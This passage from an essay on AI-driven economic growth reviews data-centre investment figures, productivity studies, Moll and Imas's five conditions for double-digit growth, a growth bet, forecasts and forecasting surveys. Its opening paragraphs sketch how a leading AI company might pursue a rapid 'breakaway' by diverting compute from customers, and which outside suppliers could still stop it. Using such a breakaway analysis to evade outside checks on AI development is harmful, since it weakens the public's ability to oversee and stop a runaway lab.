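Money is another input that comes from outside. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4's release, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and both OpenAI and Anthropic plan to sell shares to the public. Investors will want revenue, which mostly comes from letting customers use the models, and this lets rivals study and distil them. A company with enormous computing bills would find it expensive to keep its best tools private for as long as UberTool planned to.

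This would limit a slow breakaway more than a fast one. If suppliers stopped selling chips to the leader tomorrow, it would lose the 3.7-fold yearly growth in computing but might keep the threefold growth in software efficiency. On those earlier figures, progress that now takes one year would take a little over two. The leader would probably slow down more than that, because improving software also requires experiments, which need computing power. A rival that could still buy chips would soon pass it.

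A company that expected to finish within months would have less to fear. It would keep the chips it already had and could move many of them from serving customers to research. If customers were using half of its computing power, turning them away would double the amount available for research. The company would lose most of its income, but investors' money might last long enough. Suppliers of new chips would have little leverage over it in that time. Its electricity supplier would have much more, since a data centre can run on its backup generators only while their fuel lasts, but someone would have to know there was a reason to turn off the power.

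## What AI has done to growth so far, and what forecasters expect

By late 2026, AI had clearly raised investment and some prices in the United States, but economists could find little sign that it had raised productivity. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, that spending on data centres had climbed sharply. Firms and consumers are adopting AI quickly, though most firms use it lightly or not at all. American productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but most of the increase seems to have begun before chatbots and similar tools spread. Carollo and colleagues still consider large and lasting effects likely, because AI is improving fast, spreading widely and leading to further inventions.

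### What building data centres has added

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter, up from 2.2% in the second, and investment in computers and related equipment grew at a rate of 37.4%, according to *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026). It is unclear how much of the country's growth comes from AI. Estimates of its share in 2025 ranged from zero to 92%, according to The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington*.

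The estimates differ mainly in how they treat imports. If a company spends $100 on a data centre in America and $75 of that pays for equipment made in Asia, the country's gross domestic product (GDP) rises by only $25, because GDP includes only what the country produces.

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to estimate what would have happened if spending on data centres and their equipment had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026, the extra spending came to 1.3% of GDP, but imported equipment made up about 1 percentage point of that. In the simulation, the building boom raised GDP by about 0.3%. Rising share prices also made people richer and more willing to spend, which brought the total to about 0.6%.

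These figures are increases in the size of the economy, not in its growth rate. The boom began in mid-2024, so construction has added a little over a tenth of a percentage point a year to growth. If the boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, growth in the model would be about half a percentage point lower the following year.

Imports count as output in the countries that make them, so Christiano's test includes them. But even the whole 1.3% of American GDP is only about 0.3% of world output.

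Furman left out any gains in productivity, which he called "debatable and not large", so his estimate covers the growth from building data centres but not from using them. Stock prices suggest that investors expect a few companies to benefit most. Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT appeared.

### Why more code has not meant as much more software

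AI should show its effects first in programming. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. Coding activity measures how much programmers and their tools write, releases measure how much they finish, and downloads are a rough sign of whether people want the software.

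The first two figures are consistent if writing code is a little over a third of the work of a release. Suppose a release takes 100 days, 36 of them spent writing code, and AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast. The coding then takes 13 days, the other work still takes 64, and the team finishes about 30% more releases a year. AI would have to speed up testing, design and decisions about what to build before the number of releases could rise much further.

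Small effects today are poor evidence about the next decade. Liberty Street Economics (2026), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, describes an adjustment period in which productivity may not rise even as the technology improves. For example, a firm might take five of its hundred employees off their usual work to reorganise the business around AI. Output would fall by about 5% while the number of staff stayed the same, so measured productivity would also fall, even though the firm was building something it could use for years.

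A small effect can also be growing fast. If AI now added 0.1% to output and that figure doubled every year, it would reach about 13% in seven years. But the effect would be just as small now if AI were never going to matter much, so the data so far give little reason to prefer either forecast.

### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas, who think AI's capabilities are already exploding, consider growth above 10% a year "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4–5%, about twice the current American rate, as a more reasonable baseline. They were responding to much higher predictions from people in AI. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has suggested 10–15% a year, and the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner 30% or more. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas take this to mean growth of 100% a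 year, but an economy growing about 15% a year would double twice in a decade.

They recommend asking how much richer people will be in 15 years before guessing a growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in that time requires growth of 4.7% a year, and becoming ten times as rich requires 16.6%. They expect most people to guess lower growth rates this way. They are probably right, but that doesn't make the lower rates more accurate. Someone in 1800 who tried the same exercise for the next two centuries would almost certainly have guessed far too low.

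Moll and Imas accept that explosive growth is possible in theory, and say that an ordinary textbook model can produce it once machines replace workers. They argue that, in practice, five things must all be true:

1. AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things AI automates.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy a great deal of value.
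5. AI automates research, and technology then improves explosively.

The condition about spending is the least obvious. An economy's growth is roughly the average growth of its industries, weighted by how much people spend on each. If automated industries grow by 30% a year and receive 40% of spending, they add 12 percentage points to growth. If their products become so cheap that they receive only 10% of spending, they add 3 points. The rest goes to things that still need people or scarce materials, which hold back the economy's growth.

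The economist Diane Coyle raises a related concern about demand in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026). She complains that most economic studies of AI examine how much it will raise productivity, but few examine what people will want the extra output for. This is a fair criticism of the forecasts. It is hard to know how much weight to give it, though, because people may not know in advance what they will want from a new technology, just as few in 1900 could have said what they would want from a computer.

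OpenAI and Anthropic's December announcement about cryptography makes cyberattacks seem a more serious worry than they may have seemed when Moll and Imas wrote in September. But cyberattacks would have to keep doing enormous damage to cancel out 10% growth year after year.

The five conditions are probably not all necessary for fast growth, because cheap enough AI workers could push growth well above 10% a year without explosive technological progress. Moll and Imas's own textbook example relies on machines replacing labour, so explosive progress in research seems to be a second route to fast growth rather than a requirement.

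A list of five conditions can also make an outcome seem less likely than it is. If each had a 70% chance and they were independent, the chance of all five would be about 17%. But they are not independent, since an AI that could automate research would probably be good at automating other work too. The combined chance could therefore be a good deal higher. Moll and Imas's case is strongest on speed, because 10 to 15 years is a short time to automate a whole economy.

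### The bet

Moll has bet money on slow growth. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen put up $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho. Imas is not part of the bet. The fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, American output per person, after inflation, is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. A rebound from a recession would therefore not count.

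The odds imply a 20% chance of such growth, though this is not anyone's forecast. They suggest only that Moll and Ho think the chance is lower and the others think it is higher, and even this is uncertain, because $40,000 would probably matter less to Moll in a country that had just become 15% richer.

Moll could also win the bet even if the article's claim about double-digit growth turned out to be wrong. This would happen if growth reached 12% in 2032 or 20% in 2036.

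### Published forecasts and what they assume

In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (November 2025), the economist Tom Cunningham collected 14 forecasts of how much AI would add to yearly growth. They range from 0.07 to 30 percentage points, and twelve are below 3. The figures are not strictly comparable, since some measure total factor productivity and others measure output, and several are for Europe.

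The lowest estimate comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu. He assumes that AI can help with 20% of tasks and that firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. He also assumes that AI saves 27% of the labour cost of each of these tasks. Because labour is only part of total costs, he estimates that productivity will rise by at most 0.71% over ten years, or 0.07% a year.

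These inputs look very low for the AI of late 2026. Suppose instead that AI could help with 60% of tasks, firms used it for 80% of those, it saved 60% of the labour cost, and labour made up 57% of total costs. The same method would then give a gain of about 16% over ten years, or 1.5% a year. The method can't produce explosive growth with any plausible inputs, because it counts only one round of cost savings and leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up research or that its owners reinvest the gains.

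The highest figure, growth of 30% a year by 2035, comes from an Epoch AI model that includes both kinds of feedback, run under its default settings. Its lead author, Ege Erdil, does not personally expect growth that fast within ten years, so the figure is better read as a result of the model's assumptions than as his forecast.

Anthropic published three scenarios in September 2026. *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) gives the size of the American economy in each, starting from about $31 trillion in January 2026. Business Today's *What AI economy looks like?* compares the scenarios with an economy without AI.

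| Scenario | Output in January 2030 | Gain over no AI | Average growth, 2026–2030 | Growth rate quoted for the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $33.6 trillion | | 2.0% | |
| Modest | $34.1 trillion | 1.6% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Substantial | $36.3 trillion | 8.3% | 4.1% | 5.4% |
| Extreme | $44.4 trillion | 32.4% | 9.4% | 15.4% |

The averages in the fourth column follow from the dollar figures. The quoted rates of 5.4% and 15.4% are higher, presumably because they describe growth near the end of the period. In the extreme scenario, AI does nearly all knowledge work without supervision, and unemployment reaches 12%. Anthropic says this scenario would probably require recursive self-improvement and very rapid adoption.

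The 15.4% growth in a leading AI company's most extreme published scenario is below the 19% a year that Christiano's four-year doubling requires, so people can call themselves gradualists about AI and still expect faster growth than that scenario.

Anthropic does not say which scenario is most likely, according to NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026). Jack Clark, one of its founders, told NPR that AI would keep improving very fast but reach the economy more slowly than people think. Moll and Imas point out that only the extreme scenario reaches double-digit growth, but we can learn little from this because nobody has attached probabilities to the three scenarios.

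### A survey that fixes the level of AI

Forecasts of growth combine a guess about AI with a guess about the economy. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) separated the two by asking people what they expected overall and then what they would expect if AI progressed at a given speed. In the "rapid" scenario, by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do. The superforecasters in the table are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

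| Group | Yearly growth, 2025–29 | The same if AI progress is rapid | Yearly growth, 2045–49 | The same if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

These are median forecasts for the United States. On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance. They mostly cited slow diffusion as the reason even rapid progress would raise growth so little, but also cited ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

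The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026, and its scenarios already look somewhat dated. In the "slow" scenario, AI in 2030 can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. Coding agents had arguably reached that level by late 2026. But on these figures, even an economist who became certain of the rapid scenario would raise their growth forecast by only about one percentage point.

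Only about 2.5% of the experts the researchers contacted are in the final sample, so the 69 economists and 52 AI experts may not be typical. The forecasts are also quite uncertain, which the medians don't show. When Karger and colleagues combined the AI experts' individual forecasts, the 90th percentile reached 10% growth, the highest value the analysis allowed.

In a survey by Karger and colleagues, most of the disagreement about long-run growth came from different beliefs about what very capable AI would do to the economy. According to them, Cunningham thinks people disagree about growth mainly because they disagree about how capable AI will become. Both findings could be right about their own material, because the papers in Cunningham's collection describe very different AI systems, whereas the survey asked everyone to imagine the same ones.

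### Why exchanging arguments did not help

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). One question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that the median superforecaster initially gave this a 5% chance and the median AI expert 25%.

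The participants then read one another's reasoning. Rewards for predicting the other group's answers gave them a reason to understand its best arguments. By the end, the superforecasters had lowered their forecast to 2.5% while the AI experts were still at 25%, which widened the gap from fivefold to tenfold. In a follow-up study, 22 people with opposing views each spent 20 to 80 hours over two months learning to summarise the other side's arguments to its satisfaction, but their forecasts did not converge either.

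This disagreement is much wider than the one in the survey, probably because the questions differ. The survey's medians show what people consider a typical outcome, while forecasters in the tournament estimated the chance of an extreme one at any time in the rest of the century. Two people who both expect growth of 2.5% can still disagree by a factor of ten about the chance of explosive growth.

The Asterisk essay, whose author is sceptical of explosive growth, attributes the disagreement to weak arguments. Jones and Tonetti's model, for example, predicts explosive growth under some assumptions and ordinary growth under others, so it gives neither side much reason to change its mind. People therefore stay close to their starting beliefs, which come from a lifetime of experience that mostly has nothing to do with AI.

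The arithmetic of probability supports this. Suppose both groups hear an argument that they would be twice as likely to hear if an explosion were coming as if it weren't. Someone who puts the chance of an explosion at 5% should raise it to 9.5%, and someone at 25% should raise it to 40%. To get from 5% to 25%, the sceptic would need evidence about six times as likely if an explosion were coming. An economic model of an unprecedented technology is unlikely to provide evidence that strong.

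But weak arguments don't fully explain the tournament's results. The superforecasters halved their estimate while the AI experts' median didn't change, yet both should have moved in the same direction if the two groups had read the evidence the same way. Perhaps the superforecasters were persuaded mainly by one another.

Some critics, including a few economists, blame training in economics, which they say makes people worse at thinking about advanced AI. Economists learn to divide inputs into labour and capital, and tend to put AI under capital, as a tool that makes workers more productive. An AI that could do any job, start companies and invent things would be more like a large new population. When a population grows, wages need not collapse or customers run out, because the newcomers also buy things and have ideas.

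A common objection is that AIs, unlike people, do not want things for themselves. The critics reply that AIs could spend money on their owners' ambitious projects, such as curing cancer, just as some rich people spend theirs on rockets. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that nobody would buy the output, provided the owners want such projects enough to pay for them.

Training in economics explains the disagreement less well. Economists built many of the models in which AI makes growth explode. Economists in the survey did give the lowest growth forecasts for rapid AI progress, but the AI experts' median for the late 2040s was only 1.8 points higher, still far from an explosion. The superforecasters in the tournament, who thought explosive growth very unlikely, were chosen for their accuracy, not for any training in economics.
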